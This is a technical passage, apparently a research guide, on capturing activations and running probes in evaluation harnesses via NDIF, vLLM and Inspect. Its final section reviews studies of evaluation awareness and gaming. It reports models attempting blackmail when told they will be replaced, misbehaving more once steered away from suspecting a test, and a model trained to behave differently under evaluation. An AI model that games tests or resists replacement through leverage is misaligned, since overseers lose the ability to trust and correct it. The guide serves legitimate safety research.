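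That argument depended on the intervention graph, where the server could check each node against the list. Arbitrary Python is much harder to restrict, since a harmless-looking object may give access to files, the network or the model's weights. NDIF's current documentation has a section on a whitelist of Python modules for remote code. This is a different kind of safeguard, so the paper's claim that experiments can't interfere with each other doesn't necessarily hold under it.

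Because of the whitelist, code that works locally may fail remotely if it imports an SAE library or the researcher's own package. The simplest precaution is to use only PyTorch inside the trace and pass in the probe or SAE as plain tensors. Researchers also give up control of their prompts, which may rule out NDIF for evaluations with confidential test questions.

### Current capacity and access

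In June 2026, NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* listed one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each. All belong to Delta, a cluster at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The page marked the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek R1 as "warm". Presumably, "hot" means the model is ready to run and "warm" means NDIF has to load it first.

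The largest models can't all be hot because the hardware doesn't have enough memory. Eight H200s have 1,128 GB. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 810 GB at 16-bit precision, and DeepSeek R1, with 671 billion parameters, needs about 670 GB even at 8 bits, so the H200s can't hold both. Each A40 machine has 192 GB, enough for the 70-billion-parameter model but not for either of the larger two.

These models date from 2024 and January 2025, so they are well behind the best open models of late 2026. In autumn 2025, NDIF ran a pilot that let users load other models from Hugging Face. *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, the page for a beta version of NDIF's website, advertises models on demand, including checkpoints saved partway through training.

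The listed names of the two hot models lack the "Instruct" suffix, so they are base models, which Meta hasn't trained to hold conversations. This is a drawback for the lie-detection experiment, and a researcher would have to check NDIF's status page for an Instruct version or ask NDIF to load one.

NDIF offers free API keys but restricts its computing resources to educational and research users with a US affiliation or collaborator. The software has no such restriction. *eDIF* (2025) describes a project to set up a compatible cluster in Europe. The server's code has a permissive MIT license, and its documentation, NDIF's *National Deep Inference Fabric*, explains how to run a private copy with Docker. An organization with its own GPUs could put its server's address in nnsight's configuration file, keeping confidential prompts in-house while still using remote traces.

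### The 2024 speed measurements

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested nnsight's performance before it had worker threads or the current vLLM mode, so their results are mainly of historical interest. They timed activation patching on a batch of 32 short sentences. On a machine with four H100s, nnsight took 0.335 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B, while TransformerLens, pyvene and baukit took between 0.332 and 0.352 seconds. Loading the model took 21 seconds with TransformerLens and 6 seconds or less with the other libraries. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues concluded that speed was no reason to prefer one of these libraries over another.

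They then compared running nnsight directly on the cluster with sending the same job to NDIF, using OPT models with up to 66 billion parameters. Loading time grew almost in proportion to model size on the cluster and was negligible on NDIF, which already had the models in memory. Communication added a roughly constant delay to each remote request. Overall, NDIF was faster for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

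That result suits a researcher who loads a model for one quick experiment, but a benchmark loads the model once and then uses it thousands of times. If loading takes S seconds, each request takes t seconds to compute, and communication adds c seconds, then N requests one after another take

local: S + Nt, remote: N(t + c)

and the remote run is faster only when N is less than S/c. With a loading time of 20 seconds and a delay of half a second, this is the case for fewer than 40 requests. Sessions and larger batches would raise the limit, and waiting in the queue would lower it. For most researchers the stronger reason to use NDIF is that they have no machine that can hold the model at all.

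Another test compared NDIF with Petals, a system in which volunteers' computers each run some of a model's layers. The two were about equally fast at ordinary inference, but NDIF was clearly faster at activation patching because it changed the activations on the server, while Petals had to send them to the user's computer and back.

### What a harness provider would need

Inspect's nnterp provider runs nnsight, but only on the user's own hardware. Its documented settings configure the model, whereas nnsight takes `remote=True` as an argument to each trace or generate call, so there is no obvious way to switch the provider to NDIF from the command line. lmprobe, a Python library for training probes, doesn't run evaluation tasks, but its *Remote Execution* page says it can collect activations through NDIF and store them locally, so that repeated prompts don't need another request. Its developers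 warn that they haven't fully tested the remote mode, and their instructions still mention proxies.

To connect Inspect to NDIF, a developer could write a custom provider. The central part of its `generate` method might look like this:

```python
with model.generate(max_new_tokens=n, remote=True,
                    blocking=False) as tracer:
    with tracer.invoke(token_ids):
        scores = list().save()
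        for step in tracer.iter[:]:
            h = model.model.layers[15].output[0, -1]
            p = torch.sigmoid(h @ w.to(h) + b.to(h))
            scores.append(p.cpu())
    with tracer.invoke():
        reply = tracer.result.save()

while (result := tracer.backend()) is None:
    await asyncio.sleep(1)
```

With `blocking=False`, nnsight submits the job and returns immediately. The loop at the end checks once a second for a result, and Inspect can work on other samples between checks. The provider would decode `result["reply"]` into text and put `result["scores"]` in the output's metadata, where a scorer could read them. The first score belongs to the last token of the prompt and the rest to the reply.

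nnsight has no concept of a conversation. The provider has to apply the model's chat template to Inspect's messages, and it is safer to pass the resulting token IDs to nnsight than the text. Many templates already include the special token that marks the start of a text, and a tokenizer that receives the text may add another. The harness and the probe would then disagree about every token's position.

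Tool calls need the same extra code as in any other custom provider, and its details differ between model families. The Hugging Face provider's code could serve as a template, because NDIF returns the same kind of token sequence.

Retries need more care than with a commercial API. Resubmitting a job that failed with an `OutOfOrderError` will produce the same error, so the sample should fail at once. If the connection drops after submission, the job may still be running, so the provider should save the job's ID and check its status before sending another copy. If the provider has to generate a new reply, it must discard the old scores, since the new reply may be different.

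The queue is the most serious problem for large evaluations. Inspect might start dozens of samples together, and each would become a separate job on a service that other researchers share. For single-question tasks, the provider could collect the samples and send them as one session, or as multiple `invoke` blocks in one trace. But no result would arrive until the whole batch finished, and one faulty sample may cause the rest to fail.

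Agents can't benefit from bundling in the same way, because each call depends on the result of the last. In an illustrative status display in NDIF's release notes, a job spends 2.3 seconds in the queue and 0.5 seconds running. At that rate, an agent that made 20 calls would spend 46 seconds waiting in the queue and 10 seconds running jobs.

nnsight's vLLM mode would avoid the shared queue for a researcher with enough GPUs. In the documented examples, however, the script continues only when all the prompts in the trace have finished. A provider built on these examples would again have to group samples into one trace to get the benefit of continuous batching, and a slow sample could hold up the others. vLLM-Lens already provides this connection for the residual stream, so the extra work makes sense mainly for experiments that need other parts of the model or an `if` in the middle of the forward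 pass.

With either route, the log should record both the intervention and its result. *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) names nnsight and NDIF as one way to access a model's internals, and lists what any such interface should report, including stable identifiers for the run and the model, the layers and token positions, the version of the method, and the scope of what was captured. For a `steered` run in the LM Evaluation Harness, keeping the steering file can supply much of this information. In nnsight the intervention is Python code, so the provider would have to save the trace's source code with each run, along with the nnsight version, the model's revision and NDIF's job ID.

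## Storing activations and checking that they are the right ones

Activations take up far more space than the text they come from. Suppose the lie-detection experiment grows from single questions to 500 agent transcripts of 10,000 tokens each, about 20 MB of text in all. For Llama 3.1 8B, Transformers returns 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers for each token. At 2 bytes per number, that makes

33 × 4,096 × 2 = 270,336 bytes

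per token, or about 0.27 MB. One transcript takes 2.7 GB and the full set takes 1.35 TB. A single layer of the full set takes about 41 GB.

### Activations as JSON text

These figures assume binary storage. Inspect's Hugging Face provider writes activations to the log as JSON text, which takes much more space. The 16-bit value −0.0123291015625, for example, takes 16 characters and a comma. At a rough average of 15 bytes per number, the log grows by 2 MB per token, so a transcript takes 20 GB and the full set 10 TB. Zip compression would shrink the log, but a random digit takes a little over 3 bits even when compressed, so the compressed text would be about three times the size of the binary data.

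Memory may run out before Inspect writes anything. Each number in a Python list takes about 32 bytes, so the nested lists for one transcript need about 43 GB.

Agents make the problem worse because every model call returns activations for its whole prompt. If an agent reaches 10,000 tokens in 20 calls that each add 500, the calls together cover

500 + 1,000 + … + 10,000 = 105,000 tokens

and the log for that one transcript grows to about 210 GB.

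### Keeping less

The experimenter can save fewer layers, fewer positions or only the probe's output. The table counts each token once.

| What to keep | One transcript | 500 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| All 33 states, as JSON | 20 GB | 10 TB |
| All 33 states, in binary | 2.7 GB | 1.35 TB |
| Every eighth layer (four layers) | 330 MB | 164 GB |
| One layer | 82 MB | 41 GB |
| One layer, averaged over each of 40 messages | 330 KB | 164 MB |
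| All 33 states, last token only | 270 KB | 135 MB |
| One probe score per token | 40 KB | 20 MB |

*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) combines several of these savings. It stores activations only for the last token of each prompt, at every eighth layer, in float16. For Llama 3.1 8B, that would take 33 KB per prompt. This is enough to study the model's state just before it answers, but not to find where in a long reply a lie begins. Float16 can't represent numbers above 65,504, and a few entries of the residual stream can be extremely large, so the converted activations are worth checking for infinities.

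Averaging loses less than it might seem to. For a linear probe without the sigmoid, the average score over T tokens equals the score of the average activation:

(1/T) Σₜ (w·hₜ + b) = w·h̄ + b

The equality fails once the sigmoid is applied. For two tokens with raw scores of 8 and −2, applying the sigmoid to their average of 3 gives 0.95, but averaging their scores after the sigmoid gives 0.56. The experimenter therefore has to average and apply the sigmoid in the same order in training and evaluation.

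Anything larger than a few vectors per sample belongs in a binary file, with only its path in the log. As ProjectDMX describes, vLLM's own extraction feature puts the token IDs in the same safetensors file as the hidden states. This is worth copying in other tools, because the IDs show which token each row belongs to. IBM's vLLM Hook can also write safetensors files, or pass the data through shared memory. In Inspect, a file name could combine the sample's ID, its repeat number and the ID of the model call.

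Running the probe where the model runs and keeping only the scores takes the least storage. Khatri's Undercurrent library does this, and its training example saves each probe with a short description of the layer, kind of tensor and token position that the training data came from. The library uses this description to generate the settings for running the probe later, which prevents mistakes such as applying a layer-16 probe at layer 15.

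Undercurrent can run probes in the background, but by default it discards the oldest waiting activations if a probe falls behind. In a test with a deliberately slow probe, the probe scored only 479 of 1,008 activations. When another setting made the model wait for the probe, all 1,008 were scored, but throughput fell by 53%. An evaluation needs the slower setting, since otherwise scores for some tokens would be missing.

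Scores alone are not enough to train a new probe later. One compromise is to keep scores for all transcripts and activations from a single layer for a random tenth of them, which takes about 4 GB.

### Matching activations to messages

Saved activations are just rows of numbers, and the experimenter has to know which rows come from the model's own statements. A short agent run might divide like this:

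| Tokens | Part of the conversation |
|---|---|
| 0–119 | System prompt |
| 120–179 | User's request |
| 180–579 | Model's reasoning |
| 580–619 | Model's tool call |
| 620–1,419 | Tool result |
| 1,420–1,479 | Model's final answer |

The tool result makes up 54% of the tokens and the final answer 4%, so a probe score averaged over the whole run would mostly reflect text that the model didn't write.

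To build such a table, the experimenter should save the token IDs of every call's prompt and reply. The prompt's length gives the position where the reply starts, and the markers the model writes around its reasoning and tool calls show where those parts begin and end. To find the boundaries between messages in the prompt, a script can apply the chat template to the first message, then to the first two, and so on, and compare the token counts. This works only if the template formats a message the same way regardless of what follows it.

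Saved text can't replace saved token IDs, because tokenizing the text again can produce different tokens. If the model writes a word as two tokens but the tokenizer encodes it as one, the reply becomes one token shorter and every later row shifts. Tool calls carry a similar risk, because Inspect stores a call as a function name and arguments, and the template may write it out again with different spacing.

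Inspect can avoid this problem when it runs models through vLLM. According to the UK AI Security Institute, Inspect's `vllm-completions` provider can take token IDs from a message's metadata and send them to vLLM unchanged. The provider accepts only a single user message, so the caller has to format the whole conversation first. Scorers still read the message's ordinary text, which Inspect doesn't send to vLLM, so the caller must make sure that the text matches the token IDs.

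Template settings can also fail to take effect. The option `use_chat_template=false` works only when Inspect starts the vLLM server. A researcher who starts the server separately has to set the template at launch.

Undercurrent has a notation for token positions, such as `prompt[-1]` for the last prompt token and `generated[*]` for every generated token. The notation can separate the latest reply from everything before it, but not an earlier reply from a tool result, since both become part of the next call's prompt. `generated[-1]` never matches during generation because the final length is still unknown.

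Some probes avoid the problem by using only the last prompt token, which in a chat model usually belongs to the marker that opens the model's turn. Ko and colleagues include such a probe for agents. Just before each step, it estimates the probability that the agent's next action will follow instructions hidden in a tool result.

### Capturing activations or re-reading the transcript

The experimenter can also save only the tokens and run the model over them later. This takes little time. For 5 million tokens, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about

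2 × 8 billion × 5 million = 8 × 10¹⁶ operations

plus a smaller number for attention. An H100 running at 40% of its rated speed would finish in about four minutes. The token IDs for all 500 transcripts take about 20 MB, and the experimenter can choose different layers or probes afterward.

Since later tokens don't affect earlier ones, the same IDs produce the same activations apart from rounding. The difficulty is that a finished transcript often doesn't contain the same IDs. Many templates for reasoning models, including Qwen3's, remove the reasoning from turns before the latest user message. Suppose a conversation begins with a 30-token question, 400 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token answer, and the user then asks something else. (The counts leave out the template's own markers.)

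| | Position of the first answer | Text it could attend to |
|---|---|---|
| During generation | 430–479 | Question and reasoning |
| On re-reading | 30–79 | Question only |

The words of the answer are the same, but the activations come from a different context, so the probe may give a different score. Re-reading produces no activations for the reasoning, where the model may have planned a lie.

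Putting the reasoning back throughout would also be wrong, because it wasn't in the model's context during the second turn. The experimenter should treat each model call as a separate document containing its exact prompt tokens and generated tokens. If the run used a steering vector or a LoRA adapter, the second pass has to apply it at the same positions.

Some numerical difference remains even with identical tokens. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (2026) compares vLLM with SGLang, another fast engine. It reports that the engines' built-in functions for scoring existing text use different code from generation, and that these functions return probabilities that are biased relative to those the engines sample from. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis, reports small but significant differences in token probabilities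 between generating code in vLLM and re-reading it in Transformers.

Re-reading is usually better for comparing probes on an unsteered model, because every probe gets the same activations. Capturing activations during generation is better if the experiment intervenes in the run or depends on the exact activations behind a particular decision.

### Rewritten models and different engines

Two libraries can produce different activations from the same model, which is one of Dumas's objections to TransformerLens. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) tested this by extracting vectors for 21 emotions from one model with both TransformerLens and Transformers. The average cosine similarity between the two libraries' vectors was 0.999998, out of a maximum of 1. This is reassuring, but it covers only one model and one layer, and activations for individual tokens may match less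 closely than vectors for whole concepts.

The comparison depended on matching block 11 in TransformerLens with entry 12 of Transformers' `hidden_states`. TransformerLens's `HookedTransformer` can also adjust a model's weights while loading it. For GPT-2, the default adjustment removes the mean from everything the layers add to the residual stream. This leaves the model's predictions unchanged, but a probe trained on the original activations may give different scores. Loading the model with `from_pretrained_no_processing` avoids the adjustment.

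nnterp has less room for numerical error because it runs Hugging Face's own code. Its load-time tests mainly cover structure, and neither Dumas nor NDIF's *Model Validation & Testing* guide gives a numerical tolerance. A tensor from the wrong layer would still have the expected shape. nnterp also warns users whose versions of nnsight and Transformers it hasn't been tested with, which is a good reason to run its manual tests after an upgrade.

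For vLLM, Undercurrent has the clearest published threshold. Before each release, Khatri builds a tiny Llama and a tiny GPT-2 with random weights and runs both in Transformers and in vLLM. The residual streams at the first and last layers must match at every token, with a relative difference of at most 0.001:

ε = ‖h_HF − h_vLLM‖ / ‖h_HF‖

Capturing the MLP output by mistake would give an ε of around 1, so the test can easily detect that bug. But the test uses 32-bit numbers, and large trained models in 16-bit formats will not match as closely.

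IBM's equivalence claim for vLLM Hook is based on comparing the plug-in with vLLM's native extraction. Both run in vLLM, so agreement between them doesn't show whether their activations match those from Transformers.

### Precision and batch size

*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) provides the best evidence on how numerical differences affect probes. Khatri tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B in float32, float16 and bfloat16. Float32 is the most precise of these formats. Float16 and bfloat16 both take 2 bytes per number, but bfloat16 covers a much larger range with less precision. Batch size also matters, because a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, which changes the rounding.

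Khatri trained 768 probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not. Khatri trained each probe on activations in one format at a batch size of 4, then applied it to activations in the other formats and at batch sizes of 8 and 16.

| Difference between the runs | Median ε at the prompt | Different token at position 20 | Probe verdicts changed at the prompt | Probe verdicts changed at position 20 |
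|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, float32 | Under 0.0001% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Batch size, float16 | 0.13–0.17% | 3.6% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Batch size, bfloat16 | 0.5–1.3% | 25% | 0.14% | 3.6% |
| Float32 against bfloat16 | 0.4–1.0% | 32% | 0.12% | 4.4% |

At the last prompt token, no probe's accuracy changed by more than 0.47 percentage points. Results were less stable at later positions, mainly because rounding had changed which words the model wrote. By the twentieth generated token, 12.9% of verdicts changed where the two generated texts had diverged, compared with 0.15% where they still matched.

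A short calculation helps explain why the probes held up. If rounding adds an error δ to h, the raw score changes by w·δ. For an error in a random direction, this is typically about

ε‖w‖‖h‖/√d

where d is the number of entries in h. With 4,096 entries, √d is 64, so the change is 64 times smaller than if the error pointed exactly along w. Khatri found that the errors weren't purely random and were larger in directions where the data also varied more, so the real change may be somewhat bigger. But only examples close to the decision boundary are likely to flip.

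Many of these flips don't show up in accuracy, because an answer that becomes correct cancels out one that becomes wrong. Verdicts changed two to nine times as often as one would infer from the accuracy figures. Khatri therefore recommends reporting agreement example by example. For probes on generated text, researchers can use batch-invariant software (which gives the same result at any batch size), run the text through the model again under fixed settings, or measure how often verdicts change in their actual setup.

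Both of Khatri's tasks were fairly easy. Khatri acknowledges that a lie detector that has to keep false alarms very rare may be more sensitive. The tests also didn't include continuous batching or tensor parallelism.

When Gemma 3 4B ran in float16, some activations exceeded the format's range, and 80% of the saved tensors contained no valid numbers. Inspect's nnterp provider uses float16 by default, so anyone using it to run a Gemma 3 model should choose bfloat16 with the `dtype` argument.

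### From Hugging Face to vLLM

All of Khatri's runs used one software stack, so they don't show whether a probe trained on Transformers activations keeps its accuracy in vLLM. Researchers often train probes in one and use them in the other, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of how this affects accuracy. The nearest evidence concerns token probabilities. The thesis reports small differences, while a user on vLLM's forum reported in *Numerical Difference between vLLM logprobs and huggingface logprobs* that log probabilities from the two libraries can be "quite far off", with some values becoming minus infinity. A single report can't establish how common this is.

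If correctly captured vLLM activations differ from those in Transformers by about 1%, as in Khatri's bfloat16 runs, a probe should give mostly the same verdicts on the same tokens. That is a guess, but it would be simple to test. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (2026) varies the backend while keeping weight precision and hardware fixed, and the same design would work for probes. A researcher would run identical token IDs through both engines, apply one probe to both sets of activations and count the verdicts that change.

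### Quantized weights

Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision, often 8 or 4 bits, to save memory. This changes the model itself, and the evidence on how it affects the model's internals is mixed.

In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) found no drastic change in neuron behavior at 4 or 8 bits. The number of neurons that were almost never active stayed about the same, though other effects varied by model and task. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) cites 2025 work by Chhabra and Khalili, who found that the direction associated with refusing requests survived 8-bit quantization and AWQ, a popular method that usually uses 4 bits.

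*From Latent Space to Jacobian Space* (2026) measured how well safety-related content could be read from inside several small models. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the score stayed between 0.78 and 0.80 whether the model ran on CPU or GPU and whether it used 32-bit or 16-bit numbers. The 4-bit format NF4 had larger effects on two smaller models, lowering the score of a 0.5-billion-parameter model from 0.56 to 0.43 and raising that of a 135-million-parameter model from 0.58 to 0.67.

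Ordinary benchmarks don't reliably reveal such changes. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) identified ten cases in which a quantized model kept or improved its quality scores while its refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Probes based on the refusal direction were poor at identifying the dangerous cases. A direction can therefore survive quantization while the behavior linked to it changes. Anyone who moves a probe to a quantized model should test it again on labeled examples from that model.

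### Checks before a long run

A good first check is to print each token of one transcript next to its row number and its part of the conversation, which quickly exposes a shifted row or missing reasoning. The number of rows should equal the number of tokens the model processed, which is usually one fewer than the total in the transcript.

The next step is to run the same token IDs through the evaluation backend and a trusted reference, normally Transformers. For two tensors `a` and `b` with one row per token, the comparison takes a few lines:

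```python
def compare(a, b, w, bias):
    a, b = a.float(), b.float()
    eps = (a - b).norm(dim=-1) / a.norm(dim=-1)
    cos = torch.cosine_similarity(a, b, dim=-1)
    flips = ((a @ w + bias > 0) != (b @ w + bias > 0))
    return eps.median(), eps.max(), cos.min(), flips.float().mean()
```

AWS's *neuron framework equivalence* guide, for people moving models to Amazon's own AI chips, suggests a threshold for comparing embeddings, the vectors that some models produce to represent a text. In bfloat16, a cosine similarity above 0.999 counts as a pass, and correct versions typically reach 0.9999. For a small error at right angles to h,

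cos ≈ 1 − ε²/2

so 0.999 allows an ε of about 4.5% and 0.9999 about 1.4%. The stricter figure is close to the rounding differences that Khatri measured, which makes it a better target for activations.

The guide also recommends comparing two unrelated prompts, which should score far lower, roughly 0.3. This control is important for the residual stream, where a few huge entries can make any two activations look similar. Comparing neighboring layers is also useful because it shows whether the test would detect activations taken from one layer too early or too late.

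Comparing individual entries is less reliable. AWS points out that dividing each error by the entry's own size produces false alarms for entries near zero, so its test for attention and MLP outputs divides by the largest entry in the tensor and allows errors of up to 1%. That rule would be too lenient for a residual stream in which one entry is 300 and most are around 0.2. It would accept errors of up to 3, so the small entries could all be wrong and still pass.

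If the backends disagree, a third run helps find the cause. AWS's *vLLM Neuron Logit Validation Design* compares the new system with both a float32 baseline and an ordinary bfloat16 run, forcing all three to process the same tokens. If the new system is about as far from float32 as the bfloat16 run is, rounding probably explains the difference, while a much larger gap suggests a bug. NVIDIA's *Add New Models* guide also recommends comparing token log probabilities between vLLM and Transformers, and warns that batch sizes above one can give larger errors.

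The experimenter should run a few samples alone and again in a full batch with other prompts, because testing one request at a time cannot reveal whether rows from different requests have been mixed up. Small rounding differences between the two runs are normal, but a large change in the stored activations means that rows have been mixed up.

Finally, the probe needs to be tested on labeled answers from the evaluation's own backend, at the decision threshold that the experiment will use. The sample has to be large enough to detect rare changes in the probe's verdict between the two backends. If none of 1,000 independent answers changes verdict, the true rate is probably below about 0.3%. The log should record the software versions, chat template, number format and batch settings, so that anyone who later changes one of them knows to repeat the checks.

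## Evaluations that have used model internals

Most published work that combines behavioral tests with access to model internals is about whether models recognize that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If a model also behaves differently as a result, they call it evaluation gaming. Black-box tests are poorly suited to this problem because the model may have changed the behavior they record in response to being tested. Researchers can also search a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found such remarks only very rarely and treats them as a lower bound on evaluation awareness, since a model may recognize a test without writing about it.

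### Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic encountered the problem of evaluation awareness with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The model gave no misaligned responses in Anthropic's safety tests before release, but its reasoning mentioned being evaluated more than 80% of the time, according to Papernotes' *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed*, a summary of later research.

According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic's researchers then found that SAE features related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, became more active during post-training (the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant). They used these features to steer the model away from evaluation awareness and repeated the tests. Misaligned behavior rose from zero to roughly 8%.

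Internal access changed the finding here. The reasoning text had already given a reason to distrust the zero, but it couldn't show what the model would do without the suspicion. The 8% figure applies to a steered model in honeypots, artificial scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave, so it isn't an estimate of how often Claude misbehaves with real users. According to Papernotes, different steering vectors also gave contradictory results. Anthropic ran the experiment on its own systems, and nobody outside the company has the weights to repeat it.

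### GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5

Outside researchers can run such experiments on open-weight models. Read and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, found evaluation gaming in Zhipu's GLM-5 and evaluation awareness in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. They didn't find the same in smaller models.

Model size therefore mattered for the choice of software. A researcher who tested only a model that fits on one GPU might have concluded that open models don't have the problem. GLM-5 used 20 GPUs in the vLLM-Lens speed test, and the plug-in's developers cite this research as a reason for supporting such large models. Size may not be the cause of the problem, since these models also differ from smaller ones in their training.

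One of the tests was Anthropic's blackmail scenario, in which a model working as a company's email agent learns that it will be replaced and finds compromising information about the person responsible. In about a quarter of its runs, Kimi K2.5 mentioned being evaluated, and it was about as likely to attempt blackmail in those runs as in the others. This comparison needs only the transcripts, but it can miss a real effect, so recognizing the test may have mattered even though the rates were similar.

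Suppose the model recognizes the test in a share a of runs and mentions it in a smaller share q. Let b₁ be the blackmail rate when it recognizes the test and b₀ the rate when it doesn't. The runs that don't mention a test are a mixture, with a blackmail rate of

((a − q)b₁ + (1 − a)b₀) / (1 − q)

If a is 80%, q is 25%, b₁ is 10% and b₀ is 40%, the silent runs have a rate of 18%. The researcher would see a gap of 8 percentage points when the real effect is 30. If the model recognizes the test every time, the gap disappears. Kimi's equal rates could therefore mean that awareness has no effect on its behavior, or that it was aware in nearly every run.

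Steering avoids this problem because the researcher changes the model's awareness directly instead of sorting runs by what the model wrote. The institute's Model Transparency team tried steering on GLM-5, following Anthropic's method of adding a vector at every layer. The most detailed account, Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, is an AI-generated news article, so its details need checking against the team's own report.

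The team made each vector from a pair of contrasting texts, such as one describing an evaluation and one describing a real deployment. As controls, it used pairs unrelated to either, including one that differed only in whether a woman placed a book on the top or bottom shelf. According to Smith, the book vector changed the blackmail rate about as much as a vector meant to suppress evaluation awareness. Steering toward the bottom shelf usually led to blackmail, while steering toward the top shelf led to no blackmail and many remarks about being evaluated.

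One possible explanation is that the book vector happened to overlap with the model's representation of evaluations. In that case, the control wasn't neutral, and awareness could still affect blackmail. Another is that adding almost any large vector at every layer disturbs the model enough to change a finely balanced decision. The blackmail rates alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. The team still considers it likely that Anthropic's experiments revealed real evaluation gaming, but advises caution about safety claims that depend on steering.

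A single control vector is clearly not enough. With k unrelated vectors of the same norm, of which m change the blackmail rate at least as much as the intended vector, a simple rank test gives

p = (m + 1)/(k + 1)

If none of 19 control vectors has as strong an effect as the intended vector, p is 0.05, whereas with only five controls p can't fall below about 0.17. vLLM-Lens makes running many controls practical because each request can have its own vector.

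### A model with a known secret

Nobody knows how GLM-5 or Claude would behave if it believed it was deployed, so there is no correct answer to compare with the steered result. Hua, Qin and colleagues addressed this in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (ICLR, 2026) by training a model whose behavior in tests differed from its behavior in deployment in a known way.

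The model wrote Python type hints more often in tests than in deployment, a harmless difference that was easy to measure. Type hints are optional notes on the kind of data a function accepts, as in `def double(x: int)`. According to Papernotes, the model was a 49-billion-parameter version of Llama Nemotron.

Hua and colleagues first continued the model's pretraining on two sets of documents about the model itself, one describing its use of type hints in evaluation but not in deployment, and the other its ability to recognize a particular cue that always meant a test. They then used expert iteration, which here meant sampling many answers in evaluation settings, keeping the ones with type hints and training the model on them. They intended these steps to imitate how evaluation awareness could develop naturally, with a model first reading about its own tests and then learning to do well in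 them.

The steering vector came from the original model, before any of this training, so it couldn't contain anything the model had learned about type hints or the cue. This matches the situation of a real evaluator, who may suspect that a model games tests but has no examples of it doing so. When Hua and colleagues added the vector, the model behaved in evaluations as it did in deployment.

This is stronger evidence than a higher blackmail rate, because the researchers knew which behavior should appear. However, it is unclear how well the result carries over to other behaviors. A habit planted during a short period of training may be easier to steer than one that developed throughout post-training. Blackmail also takes several steps of planning that a strong vector could disrupt, whereas type hints are a matter of coding style.

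Hua and colleagues used their own research code, but the experiment would fit a harness quite well. One vector applies to every prompt, and a scorer can detect type hints by parsing the generated code. The LM Evaluation Harness's `steered` model type could run the prompts with and without the cue as two tasks.

### What else a steering vector changes

The name a researcher gives a steering vector may describe only part of what the vector does. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five supposedly different traits of AI agents, but all five mainly changed how inclined the model was to act independently. The effect for autonomy was large, at 1.04 standard deviations. The traits differed only in secondary ways, such as which types of tools the model used.

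In the blackmail test, a vector that made GLM-5 more willing to take initiative would produce more blackmail whether or not it affected evaluation awareness. This is a serious concern, so the researcher would have to check whether the vector also increases initiative in harmless tasks.

Steering in opposite directions along a vector can also have separate effects. *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment* made a vector from activations at the last token before the reply, using 270 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair suggested that a program would grade the answer, and the other suggested that a human would. Steering toward the automated grader made the model behave worse in fictional scenarios involving murder and corporate espionage. A follow-up in the discussion of that paper tested whether the cause was the automated grader or the absence of a human, and found that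 steering toward a human grader reduced misalignment. Several of the vectors were also similar to each other, possibly because they shared a direction for the presence of any grader.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) shows that the other common objection, that steering simply damages the model, doesn't always hold. Steering a model toward generosity in games about dividing money changed how much it gave away as well as how it talked, and most of the effect came at moderate strengths, up to a coefficient of about 3. At high strengths, the model's replies became less coherent. It sometimes switched between English and Chinese, and its final choices stopped matching its stated reasoning.

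That mismatch would be especially misleading in a study of evaluation awareness, where researchers rely on the model's reasoning to see whether it still suspects a test. *Persona Vectors in Games* also found that steering away from generosity had weaker and less predictable effects than steering toward it. If the same is true of evaluation awareness, steering away from it may leave much of it in place.

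Capability tests address part of the objection. The GLM-5 team monitored scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and BFCL, a test of tool calling, to check that steering hadn't badly damaged the model. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (2025) also tracked performance while steering several open reasoning models toward and away from test awareness. Steering significantly changed safety behavior, and the effects differed between models. Microsoft hosts the paper's code in a separate repository.

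A stricter control would use unrelated vectors that lower the MATH and BFCL scores by the same amount as the intended vector. If only the intended vector then changes the blackmail rate, general damage to the model is a poor explanation for the change.

Another, less familiar risk is that a steering vector intended to hide a test could reveal it. *Steering Awareness* reports that researchers can train models to detect steering, and raises the possibility that a model that noticed it would become more suspicious of a test. The models needed training to detect steering, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models can.

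### Probes for tests and for lies

A probe doesn't change the model's behavior, so it doesn't damage the model, but it is hard to know what the probe has learned to detect. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained one linear probe per layer to tell test prompts from deployment prompts. Each probe's direction was the average activation on test prompts minus the average on deployment prompts.

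Such a probe could easily learn superficial features, such as the multiple-choice options that often appear in test prompts but rarely in real users' messages. The study split the answers evenly between options A and B, which prevented the probe from relying on the letter. It also reported results with and without SAD, a dataset of questions about a model's own situation, because some of the probes had been trained on SAD, which would have inflated their scores.

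The study then applied the probes to four datasets that safety researchers use to test deception. The probes classified existing safety evaluations as tests, which suggests that the model represents these prompts as artificial. If the deceptive prompts in a dataset seem more artificial than the honest ones, a lie-detection probe can score well by detecting artificiality rather than deception.

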